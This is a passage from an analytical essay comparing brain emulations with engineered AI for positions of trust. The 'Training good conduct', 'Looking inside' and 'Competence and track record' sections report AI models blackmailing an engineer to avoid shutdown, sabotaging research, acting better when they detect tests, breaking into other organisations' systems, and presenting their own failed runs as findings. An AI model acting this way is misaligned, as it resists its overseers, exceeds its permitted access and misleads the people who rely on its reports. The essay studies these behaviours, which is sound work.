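Bradley and Saad use the fictional case of Emma to explore what such testing might do to an emulation. In 2080, the company OpenMind builds her from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She is not a copy of any one person, but she eventually has the mental abilities of a normal adult, and the science of the time strongly suggests she is conscious. The company secretly puts her in virtual situations that set her values against the interests of humanity. It often tricks her into thinking she has escaped, then offers her apparent chances to copy herself, change her goals or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It regularly erases her memory even when she behaves well, in case she has begun to form a plan. Later it subjects her to betrayal, exclusion and bereavement to see whether her goals survive.

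OpenMind is training Emma as well as testing her, which weakens the tests as evidence. An emulation that a company adjusts until it passes may only have become good at passing tests. Adjusting a copy of a real person would also make it less faithful, so the person's record would be a worse guide to how the copy will behave.

Emma experiences about ten million years at this stage, in just under two calendar years. At $8,000 per hour of experience, the rate that follows from Binder's estimate, that would cost about $700 trillion. The moral objection doesn't depend on that scale. Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma in ten ways, through her creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Testing a judge need not involve all ten, but it could hardly avoid deception and surveillance. It would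 also waste minds, since the 373 trials described earlier would end with the deletion of 373 copies.

Bradley and Saad raise three objections to the defence that Emma's life is good on balance, or that OpenMind could offer her enough pleasure to make up for the harm. A company under market pressure probably wouldn't pay for this, a benefit doesn't generally cancel a wrong, and treating one Emma well does nothing for the others that the company has destroyed. They also reject self-defence as an excuse for most of the deletions, because OpenMind knowingly created the danger. They don't claim that ethical testing is impossible.

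Consent is a better defence when the emulation copies one person, who can agree to the tests before the scan. *Shulman On Superorgs* adds that ems can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. Hanson also expects ems to see a spur's end as something they have chosen not to remember, rather than as a death. Philosophers disagree about similar cases. In a 2009 survey cited by Shulman, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that people survive if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought they die. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard if someone has engineered it, or if one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into a huge exploited underclass. Consent given before the scan also might not matter to a copy during a distressing test, such as being told falsely that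 its daughter is dead.

Salamon said that moral objections might prevent this treatment, and compared it to the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Legal rights for emulations could also rule out many of the tests. Employers would then have to rely mainly on the original's career, and would know no more about the emulation than about a living person with an equally good record.

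### The symmetry objection

Nearly all these methods would work on any software that people can copy. Developers can save an engineered AI, test it in simulated situations, restart it and erase it. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, an institution could preserve human minds and ask them about later choices if brain emulation were available, and could otherwise preserve engineered minds for the same purpose. The forgetful inspector that Bostrom and Shulman describe could also be an engineered AI. Testing may therefore give principals a reason to prefer an emulation to a biological human, but it gives them little reason to prefer one to engineered AI.

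Engineered AI is also much cheaper to test. On Binder's estimate of 200 to 2,500 AI copies for each emulation, the series of trials that costs $2.5 million for an emulation would cost about $1,000 to $12,000 for the AI. With the full $2.5 million, a developer could run at least 74,000 trials. If those trials covered the right kinds of approach, they would almost certainly expose a weakness that one approach in a thousand could exploit.

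Emulations keep two small advantages over engineered AI. Testers know from long experience what tempts people, so they have a better idea of which trials to run on an emulation. Safes also work best for people who can send copies of themselves. Someone who hears a yes from their own copy has almost as much reason to believe it as if they had heard the evidence themselves. They would first have to learn to trust an AI delegate. Only emulations could use safes this way, though, because a biological person would die in the scan needed to make a copy.

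Moral concerns might put emulations at a disadvantage to engineered AI. Bradley and Saad think their ten challenges apply equally to advanced AI systems that merit moral consideration, but people will probably be more doubtful that an engineered AI can suffer than that a faithful copy of a human can. If legislatures protected emulations first, developers could keep testing engineered AI in ways no longer legal for emulations, and might also find its internal states easier to read.

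## Whether engineered AI can earn the same trust

The more trustworthy engineered AI becomes, the weaker the case for paying extra for an emulation. Developers can look inside a model, retrain it when it misbehaves and test it far more cheaply than they could test an emulation. A language model learns human values and manners from human writing. Evidence about how models behave also builds up quickly, because many people use the same few models.

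Unlike any evidence about emulations, this evidence comes from real systems. But much of it comes from the companies that sell those systems, and it is mixed on whether engineered AI can earn the same trust.

### Training good conduct

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of its own models. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of staged scenario, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22 per cent of the time on average.

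Training the model on thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations helped surprisingly little. The examples worked much better when the AI in them also explained its ethical reasons. The most efficient training material was a small set of conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a temptation but faced none itself.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misconduct rate |
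|---|---|---|
| none | none | 22% |
| examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| the same, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| more examples with ethical reasons | about 85 million | 1% |
| advice to people in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although nobody had written the stories with blackmail in mind. Improvements of this kind also lasted through later training by trial and error.

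For a position of trust, the models' results on tests unlike their training matter most. The model trained on advice did best on a separate, broader audit of its conduct. Training on close imitations of the temptation tests improved the scores on those tests without reducing misconduct in the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky, because it makes bad conduct harder to detect without removing much of it.

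Examples of good behaviour may not be enough to teach an AI the intended values, because they fit more than one set of values. A clerk who never steals may be honest or may be afraid of getting caught. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents about different descriptions of their intended character, then gave both the same training in good conduct. The models could end up with different values. Developers can therefore influence what a model learns from examples, but they cannot tell what it has learned from the examples alone.

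A later assessment from Anthropic was less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some methods generalized but the most obvious one did not. The May experiments also used small and medium-sized models that are now outdated. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations where Claude would choose to do something catastrophic, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

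The tests are meant to provoke misconduct, so the misconduct rates are not yearly chances of disaster. But suppose that a post with $10 billion at stake brings one such temptation a year, and that giving in loses the full amount. An AI that gave in 22 per cent of the time would lose $2.2 billion a year on average, so a reliable emulation would be well worth $80 million. At 1 per cent, the average loss would be $100 million, and even a flawless emulation would be only slightly better value. If better training cut the rate to 0.7 per cent, the average loss would fall to $70 million and the AI would be the better choice.

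Nobody knows how often an emulation would give in to the same temptations. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that began as an internal document at Anthropic, says that most current language models are pretty well aligned. It calls it a close call whether to prefer the values that Claude 3 Opus or a median human would hold after learning more and thinking for longer. This is one person's opinion, written for the company that made the model. It also concerns the values each would hold on reflection, and either might act differently when offered a bribe. And an employer would not emulate a median human if an unusually honest one had volunteered. Still, people who expected engineered minds to have utterly alien goals would have found the comparison absurd.

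Retraining is also becoming easier. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude, working by itself, trained models to do better on public tests for faults such as deception and flattery. Correcting a biased emulated judge would require slow and possibly harmful changes to a simulated brain. But a model that trains other models could learn to improve their scores without removing their faults, and people have to trust it not to pass on faults of its own.

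### Looking inside

Binder thinks language models are better understood than an emulation would be, partly because of how much people can see of what happens inside the models.

A computer can record every number in a language model as it runs, and could record the state of every simulated neuron in an emulation. Interpreting these recordings is difficult in both cases. Neuroscientists have studied brains for far longer than anyone has studied language models, but they have never had a complete recording of a human brain. AI researchers have complete recordings of their models and can repeat an experiment as often as they like.

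The Jacobian lens is a tool that reads out concepts an AI model is using partway through a calculation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages many such tables into one that translates the model's internal state into words. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts the internal states into groups, fits a table to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version was better at finding the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning. The result is preliminary, and their team asks readers to treat it like something a colleague might mention at a lab meeting. With a good enough lens, an auditor might learn that an AI had considered forging an invoice even though it never wrote about forgery.

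Other findings suggest that models may be easier to interpret than people thought. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the LessWrong user testingthewaters, begins with work by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations from a model increased its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, and that most neurons seemed to have one identifiable function. The post notes that outsiders cannot tell whether this holds for the leading companies' models, because their designs are secret.

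Knowing what a neuron does is still far from knowing why a model made a decision. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that developers do not understand how their own AI works. Binder's claim is therefore only that models are easier to interpret than emulations would be, which is a low standard.

Even limited visibility into a model's internal activity can be useful. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the misconduct rate on existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with suspecting a test, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the misconduct rate rose to about 8 per cent. Kutasov and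 colleagues add that Anthropic had trained the model on imitations of the blackmail test, which is another reason to distrust its good scores.

An employer would want to do the same to an emulated judge, who might also refuse a bribe only because the offer looked staged. Nobody knows how to find and remove that suspicion in a simulated brain without disturbing the rest of the judge's thinking. For now, this is the best support for Binder's view.

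The advantage could shrink, however. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors can read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports growing concern that this monitoring will stop working as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers will need tools like the lens to improve quickly just to see as much of their models' reasoning as they do now. Emulation research would also produce new tools for reading brains, so a comparison made today may not hold when the first emulation exists.

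### Competence and track record

An agent can have excellent motives and still be a poor judge or manager. The research group Epoch AI tested leading models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a human had submitted it.

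The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding, than at work that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An auditor making this kind of mistake could accuse an honest company of fraud because of an error in the auditor's own spreadsheet.

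*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models also preferred their own work to better work by humans, which is a serious fault in a reviewer of other people's decisions.

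Because of these weaknesses, a mind with good human judgement could still have an advantage, but that advantage is shrinking. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. An emulation's judgement would stay about as good as that of the person it came from.

Some alarming failures of AI in use count against the claim that engineered AI is already fit for positions of trust. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Anthropic has published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

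A developer can learn from such failures in a way that the employer of a disgraced official cannot, because a correction that works benefits every copy of the next model. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident and gives the company's view that users can now delegate to the model and trust its judgement with more confidence. But the model's written reasoning also became harder to monitor, so users have less evidence to support that confidence.

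The sheer amount of work that AI does gives it a better record than any individual could have, at least for common kinds of failure. Suppose that 1,000 firms use one model to approve 10,000 payments each, and that after a year their auditors, who would notice any fraud, have found none. If the model's true rate of fraud were 3 in 10 million, the chance of such a clean year would be

(1 − 3 × 10⁻⁷)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.05,

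so the true rate is probably lower still. An emulated treasurer who approved 10,000 payments a year would need a thousand years to show as much.

The same record says little about rare temptations. If each firm gives the model a real chance to take control of all its money only once in a century, the 1,000 firms will have given it about ten such chances during the year. A model that would take one in four of them has a

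0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056,

or almost 6 per cent, chance of a clean record. By the time the firms had seen enough of these chances to be confident, they would probably be using a different model. Epoch's leading models in October were Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and by November it was reporting on Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A judge's long career is a much smaller record, but it belongs to one person throughout.

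### Chains of trust

Even if an AI deserved complete trust, most people would have no way to tell. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an AI's honesty is hard to verify, especially if it can think strategically. The engineers who built it might verify its honesty and still fail to persuade the public, in which case citing the AI's opinion could not settle a controversial question.

One proposal is that people who cannot judge an AI system themselves could rely on chains of human trust. A farmer who knows nothing about AI might trust a farmers' union, whose adviser trusts a university laboratory that has examined a particular system. A city lawyer might trust a different group of experts, who have examined a different system. If both systems are honest and give the same answer to a question, the farmer and the lawyer can both accept it without trusting each other's experts.

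Long chains are fragile, but several of them together can be strong. If a chain has four links and each is sound 95 per cent of the time, the whole chain is sound in only about 81 per cent of cases. Three such chains, leading to three different systems, would all fail together in

(1 − 0.95⁴)³ ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 per cent of cases, provided that they fail independently. They often won't, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes and the experts may all have relied on the same information from a developer. Agreement among the systems is therefore weaker evidence than this figure suggests.

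People may also refuse to trust an AI system because they dislike its conclusions. Bostrom and Shulman expect that if accurate AI systems contradict a religion's or political movement's factual claims, some believers will reject those systems and demand others that share their beliefs. They think agreement is more likely before anyone knows what the systems will conclude, because partisans who are sure they are right have reason to support an impartial method.

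An emulation would also need chains of trust, because ordinary people could not check that the scan was accurate or that nobody had altered the result. But if the original was a local judge, many people would have their own firsthand opinion of the judge's character, and would have to rely on experts only for the claim that the emulation was a faithful copy. With engineered AI, they would have to rely on experts for nearly everything until they had seen enough of its work to judge it themselves.

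### Treaty bots

Bostrom and Shulman propose "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement between parties who distrust each other. Suppose two rival states promise not to prepare for war. A large military exercise might be routine or a rehearsal for an invasion, and under an ordinary treaty each government would judge for itself which it was. The states could instead give an AI access to both armies' records and let it decide whether an exercise broke the agreement. Many such jobs would require an AI with at least human-level ability.

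The AI's commitment to the treaty could be copied exactly, so it might outlast the officials who signed. This would allow some agreements that depend too much on judgement to write into a legal contract. It could also preserve bad arrangements, since an AI could enforce a dictator's rule as reliably as it could protect a minority's rights. It would not help two governments that could not agree on terms.

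If the states build a treaty bot together, one side could hide a flaw in it. Having the less expert side design the bot and the more expert side inspect it reduces that danger, but Bostrom and Shulman note that this fails if the less expert side cannot build a good enough bot. When the gap in skill is wide, both methods may fail. The expert side could also find an accidental weakness while inspecting the bot and not disclose it. Today's language models would be poor treaty bots because even their own developers cannot interpret them well enough to rule out a hidden flaw.

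A government could more easily use such a system to enforce its own rules if it trusted everyone who worked on it. Rivals have no common group of developers they all trust.

Two states might find it easier to agree on a person than on an engineered AI. They could choose a retired diplomat whom both had dealt with for decades, and let an emulation of that diplomat rule on breaches of their agreement. A state with few AI experts can still judge a diplomat's record. But it would need its own experts to monitor the scan and then the computer running the emulation, since the other side could tamper with either, and those experts might be as hard to find as AI experts. The living diplomat would also be far cheaper, so an emulation is the better choice only when the agreement has to last longer than a human life.

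### Engineered AI that resembles people

Developers could try to give engineered AI the qualities that make people trust an emulation. To some extent this happens without much effort, because modern training tends to produce AI that behaves like a human. Anthropic's persona selection model tries to explain why. Developers can also do it on purpose. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 stories whose AI characters showed good mental health by setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding the stories to other training documents cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the characters' good mental health mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

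A humanlike manner is the easiest quality for an engineered AI to copy, and it is poor evidence of the AI's other qualities. An AI judge that hesitates before passing a harsh sentence and sounds sorry afterwards may make the defendant more willing to accept the ruling, but a developer could build the same behaviour into an AI that decides cases at random.

An engineered AI can also easily copy stated values, which are better evidence of its character if it acts on them. In the experiments with constitutional documents, models that knew the constitution better tended to blackmail less often. But the humanlike character did not always control everything the system did. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a research-sabotage test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models also answered questions about their own beliefs differently from questions about Claude's beliefs, and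 Kutasov and colleagues still found this gap in the later Claude Opus 4.5. People can play a part too, but a change of name does not usually lead an honest accountant to commit blackmail, and an accurate emulation of that accountant should be equally stable.

Engineered AI can give readable reasons, perhaps better ones than most people can. After the training on advice, Claude Sonnet 4 responded to the blackmail scenario by setting out its options, rejecting blackmail as a violation of someone's privacy, and accepting that the company had a right to replace it. Readable reasons let other people criticise a decision and appeal against it. They don't prove that the stated reasons caused the decision, and the model may have done some thinking that it didn't write down. Human judges may also leave their real motives out of their opinions, so an emulation would have no clear advantage in this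 respect.

An engineered AI cannot be descended from a known person. Developers could train a model on every opinion a respected judge had written but, like the model trained on a diary, it would have to guess on anything the opinions did not cover. The judge's record would therefore be much better evidence of how an accurate emulation of the judge would behave than of how such a model would. The generic emulations that Schons expects first would lack this advantage too.

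An emulation's descent from a known person is useful mainly as a substitute for experience with the emulation itself. If an engineered AI had served as a judge for thirty years without anyone changing it, its rulings would be better evidence of its character than a dead judge's career would be of the character of that judge's emulation. But someone would have to keep the same model on the bench for decades while developers released cheaper and more capable ones every few months.

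## Public acceptance of emulations as decision-makers

Many people would rather have a human than a machine decide their case, even if the machine would decide it just as well. If they counted an emulation as human for this purpose, emulations would have an advantage over engineered AI that developers could not remove by making the AI more reliable. This preference could matter a great deal in courts and legislatures, even if it had nothing to do with how trustworthy emulations were.

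Some researchers have compared people's reactions to human and AI decision-makers, and others have asked what people think of mind uploading. Applying these results to emulations takes some guesswork, because none of them asked participants whether they would accept a ruling or an order from an emulated person.

### Reactions to human and AI decision-makers

The early experiments seemed to contradict one another, as Aydin and Malle recount in *Dissociated Responses to AI* (2024). In 2014 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported algorithm aversion, a tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than a human. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported algorithm appreciation, a tendency to rely more on an algorithm's advice than on a person's. Hou and Jung later suggested that the results depended largely on how experimenters described the algorithm,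 because people took its advice if it sounded more expert than a human and rejected it if it sounded less expert.

Aydin and Malle suspected that people could dislike an AI adviser yet value its advice. They gave 196 people two legal cases that divided opinion almost evenly, one about parole and one about an insanity plea. Participants said how they would decide, read an argument from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and then gave their view again. The arguments shifted their views by about 5 to 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made no significant difference. In a second experiment, 211 people each heard a human and an AI argue opposite sides of one case. The AI was again about as persuasive as the human, but people thought less of it.

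| Average rating in the second experiment | Human adviser | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, parole case (0 to 100) | 62.1 | 50.6 |
| Approval, insanity plea (0 to 100) | 68.7 | 45.4 |
| Trust in competence and reliability (0 to 5) | 3.47 | 3.14 |
| Trust in moral qualities (0 to 5) | 3.48 | 2.54 |

The gap in approval was 0.41 standard deviations in the parole case and 0.82 in the insanity case, which is large given that only the decision-maker's label changed. The gap came mostly from doubts about the AI's integrity and goodwill. It disappeared when Aydin and Malle adjusted for participants' lower moral trust in the AI, but adjusting for doubts about the AI's competence removed only about half of it.

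This result is encouraging for emulations, since the main argument for them is that they inherit the character of a known and decent person. However, the participants were only observers and the AI only gave advice. People might react more strongly to an AI deciding whether they went to prison. Participants who disapproved of the AI were also no less swayed by it, so dislike reported in a survey may have little effect on what people do.

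A 2025 article in HKUST Business Review reported that employees judged identical messages less benevolent when they believed an AI manager had sent them. In further studies with over 1,500 US employees, people strongly preferred a human manager when they wanted emotional support, for instance in a crisis. The preference was weaker for routine matters such as requests for time off, where an AI could earn comparable trust by being reliable.

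This pattern does not help emulations much. Employees who want comfort from a manager usually want it from their immediate boss, and a company can hire a kind human for that job at a small fraction of an emulation's price. The expense might be justified for the chief executive of a very large company, but that person seldom has to comfort most of the staff.

Judges are a more promising case. For *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. AI judges were the most feared or second most feared in every country. On a scale from 0 to 100, average fear across the six jobs ranged from below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China to above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States.

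Dong and colleagues thought that people fear an AI in a job when they doubt it can have the traits the job needs. Participants rated how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a person in each job should be, and to what extent AI could ever have each trait. The number of requirements that participants thought AI could meet explained 40 per cent of the variation in average fear between jobs and countries. But it explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in individuals' answers, and fear was only about one point lower for each extra requirement met.

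If those figures carried over to emulations, someone who thought AI had none of the traits and an emulation had all eight would fear the emulation only about eight points less. The theory's predictions of how much people fear AI judges were also consistently too low, so people must object to something besides a lack of warmth or fairness. Whether that objection would extend to an emulated judge depends on what it is.

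These attitudes may have changed since Dong and colleagues first published their results in 2024. They note that most people had never seen AI do these jobs. Familiarity could reduce the fear, or well-publicised mistakes could increase it. Some American attitudes had shifted quickly even before then. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), based on 3,500 survey responses, reports that people attributed more of a mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021 and cared more about its welfare. If people grow comfortable with AI judges, emulations will lose this advantage.

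### Attitudes to mind uploading

Surveys about uploading come closer to emulations, but they mostly measure whether people approve of the procedure. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues describe four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland. Participants read about a scientist who lets tiny machines replace his brain cells one by one and copy them to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated whether his action was immoral or irresponsible, and whether it should be illegal.

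People who cared a lot about moral purity condemned the scientist more, as did people easily disgusted by sexual matters. Science fiction fans were more approving. None of these traits has much to do with whether an uploaded person would be honest or competent, so an emulated judge's excellent record may not persuade someone who finds uploading disgusting.

In one of the studies, 160 visitors to a Finnish library read a version of the story in which the scientist moved his mind into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The destination did not significantly affect how they judged his decision. This is only weak evidence that a humanlike body would not make an emulation more acceptable, because about 40 people read each version and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants were also judging the scientist's decision, and might have cared more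 about the destination if the emulation were going to rule on their own legal case.

Approval of uploading also varies with religious belief. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) reports a survey of 1,007 people, in which average approval on a scale from 1 to 7 was 4.58 among those who believed in no afterlife, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among believers. Even the believers were close to the midpoint of 4, so this was mild disagreement and not a taboo. But the researchers wrote the scenario so that the uploaded scientist's body died, to spare respondents from considering two copies of one mind. An emulated official could have a thousand copies, which people might find much stranger than a single upload.

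According to PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, the same research also linked approval of uploading to Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. People who approve of uploading would not necessarily volunteer for it, but a public that heard about this result might still wonder what sort of person had agreed to become an emulated judge, and would want evidence of the original's character.

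*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) found general opposition to uploading among 1,099 US adults, and *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* puts the share opposed at 59 per cent. One question gave respondents the arguments that uploaded people might live longer, use fewer resources and do more good, but that they might no longer be "truly human".

A person can disapprove of uploading and still trust someone who has done it. Conversely, a libertarian might defend people's right to upload themselves but object to their judging anyone afterwards. The 59 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would reject an emulated official, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

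Pauketat and colleagues also told respondents that "robots/AIs" included virtual copies of human brains. Respondents were probably thinking of machines when they rated their trust in robots, but the definition shows how easily officials or journalists could put emulations in the same category. Employees in the HKUST studies reacted differently to the same message depending on its label, so an emulated manager might lose much of its appeal if the company listed it as an AI system.

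People might accept emulations more readily if they were acquainted with one. Thornton, Lang and Perez built a website about two fictional uploaded characters to help participants imagine the technology. They found that awareness of uploading had hardly changed over the previous few years, but people had become significantly more favourable to it. The story's sympathetic details may account for some of the favourable answers. Public affection for a popular local judge might likewise account for some of the support for a real emulation of that judge.

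Researchers could test acceptance more directly by showing three groups the same ruling and attributing it to a living judge for one group, an emulation of that judge for another and an engineered AI for the third. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of d standard deviations takes about 16 ÷ d² people per group. That is 100 people per group for a difference of 0.4, about the size of the approval gap in the parole case, and 400 for a difference of 0.2. Participants would still be guessing how they would feel about a real emulation, but their answers would at least address acceptance of emulations.

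### What people want from a human

People could prefer human decision-makers for several reasons, and an emulation might satisfy some of them and not others.

People may want a decision-maker who understands them and cares what happens to them. The employees in the HKUST studies wanted a manager who could share their feelings in a crisis. A faithful emulation of a kind person would respond to distress as that person did, and for the same reasons, though philosophers disagree about whether it would feel anything. Some of the public would readily believe that it did, since *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* found that about one in five US adults already thought some AI was sentient. Others would discount kind words from a computer, as the employees did. The original person's old friends would probably be the easiest to convince, because they could ask about things only their friend would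 know.

People may also trust someone who shares their vulnerabilities. A group of psychologists worked with places of worship to study robot priests. In their Scientific American article on the results, *The In-Credible Robot Priest and the Limits of Robot Workers*, they argue that preachers earn credibility by making sacrifices that would be senseless if they did not believe what they preached. A robot cannot do this because it gives up nothing by being celibate.

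At a temple in Kyoto, 68 per cent of visitors who had watched a robot called Mindar preach gave money, compared with 80 per cent of those who had not. Visitors chose whether to watch, so the robot's audience may have been less devout to begin with. The psychologists who studied these visitors got a similar result when they randomly assigned Taoists to hear a sermon from a human or a robot. Of those who heard the human, 30 per cent were willing to pass on a flyer for the temple, compared with 18 per cent of those who heard the robot.

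An emulated priest would remember giving up marriage, and might miss it, but fasting would be a sacrifice only if the operator simulated hunger. An emulated judge could lose its salary or reputation, and would in one sense be more vulnerable than the defendants, because an operator could delete it with one command. The public would probably underestimate this vulnerability, because people who do not consider an emulation alive will not see its deletion as a death. But the judge would not share the defendants' particular fears. Ten years in prison takes away much of a human life, and a defendant might doubt that a judge who could live for centuries understood this. The judge's memory of being mortal should help, though it would help less as the decades passed.

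People may also prefer emulations because they want someone to blame. When a judge wrongly takes away a couple's children, the parents want a person to answer for it, and a company's apology for a software error is a poor substitute. An emulation has a name, remembers making the decision and can feel ashamed of it if the copy is faithful. The public would probably find an emulation easier to blame than a language model, though no experiment has tested this. But people would want to know whom they were blaming. If one of a thousand copies made the mistake, the other 999 would still have the same character and would keep working. And if the operator erased the guilty copy the next day, the parents might reasonably feel that it had escaped punishment, or that the company had destroyed a witness. How far the law could hold an emulation responsible depends on its legal status.

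Finally, people may feel that respect for a person requires another person to judge them. Schneier (2025), in *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, would let a more accurate AI diagnose cancer, because that is a question of fact. He thinks justice is different because it is "inherently a human quality", and would leave decisions about conflicting values to humans. This feeling may be part of what Dong and colleagues' eight traits did not capture. A defendant could think an AI fair, intelligent and even warm, and still find it degrading to be sentenced by one.

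Whether an emulation satisfies the demand for a human judge depends on what makes a judge human. A faithful emulation would satisfy a defendant who wants a mind that has loved people, broken promises and been forgiven, but no evidence of fidelity would satisfy one who wants a fellow member of the species. Public opinion would probably divide along these lines, which is a serious problem for a court because it needs losing parties on both sides of the divide to accept its rulings. Lawmakers could let each defendant choose between an emulated and a living judge, but the court would then still need living judges.

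### Living humans with AI tools

Binder expects emulations to add little legitimacy as long as living people with AI tools are available. A judge with such tools can work quickly and find every relevant precedent, and the public already accepts human judges.

Other writers recommend a similar arrangement. The psychologists who studied Mindar expect people to trust human teachers and journalists who use AI, even if they don't trust robots in those jobs. Schneier imagines machines applying human-made rules and sending the hard cases to people.

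The human judge in this arrangement can become a figurehead for the AI. Aydin and Malle found that an AI's legal arguments swayed people as much as a human's, and a busy judge who reads a persuasive recommendation in every case may end up agreeing with nearly all of them. However, an emulated judge would probably use the same tools and find the same arguments persuasive. If judges are too busy to think for themselves, a court could hire 200 more human judges for the price of one emulation. It could also seat a large jury of local people, which would probably raise public confidence more than one emulation would.

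Emulations therefore add something only where hiring more people does not help, such as in an urgent decision that needs a single mind. An emulation running at five times human speed could do five hours of connected thinking about one file in an hour, which 200 people working in parallel could not. If an overseer had an hour to decide whether to let the AI system running a country's power grid cut off a city, $40,000 would be a small price for the extra thought.

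Keeping the emulation ready would cost much more. Reserving its chips all year would cost

8,760 hours × $40,000 = $350.4 million,

compared with about $1.75 million for a rota of human professionals who covered every hour. An operator could instead take the chips from other work when an emergency came, provided the emulation could start quickly enough. The useful range is also narrow. If the grid needed an answer within a second, an emulation would be as useless as a human, and if it could wait until the next morning, a human would do.

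Emulations could also let many people share the same trusted decision-maker. If a whole country admired one judge, copies of that judge could sit in a thousand courtrooms at once, and defendants in different towns could expect similar sentences for similar crimes. The copies would cost $40 million an hour, compared with $200,000 for a thousand living judges, and every town would get the judge's blind spots. Copying might also damage the legitimacy it was meant to provide, because voters who elect someone to one seat in a legislature have not agreed to let copies of that person hold 300.

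The argument is better for an office that has to last for centuries, such as ruling on a treaty or guarding a permanent endowment. Human office-holders need successors, and each succession is an occasion for a fight. With terms of 20 years, an office would change hands nine times in 200 years. If each change had a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious dispute, the chance of at least one would be

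1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37,

or 37 per cent. An emulation that worked 50 hours a year would avoid these successions. Over the whole 200 years it would experience only 10,000 hours, or five ordinary working years, so it would have little time to become rigid or forget who had appointed it. At present prices it would cost $400 million, which a large endowment or two governments could afford.

After an emulation had held a post for 200 years, nobody under its authority would have had a say in its appointment. It would also have learned about two centuries of change in brief visits, and might seem to them like someone from the past, with strong opinions about their great-great-grandparents' disputes. They would probably want a way to remove it, and each attempt to do so could cause the same sort of dispute as a succession. The emulation could outlast any living official, but it would still need to win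 the consent of each generation.

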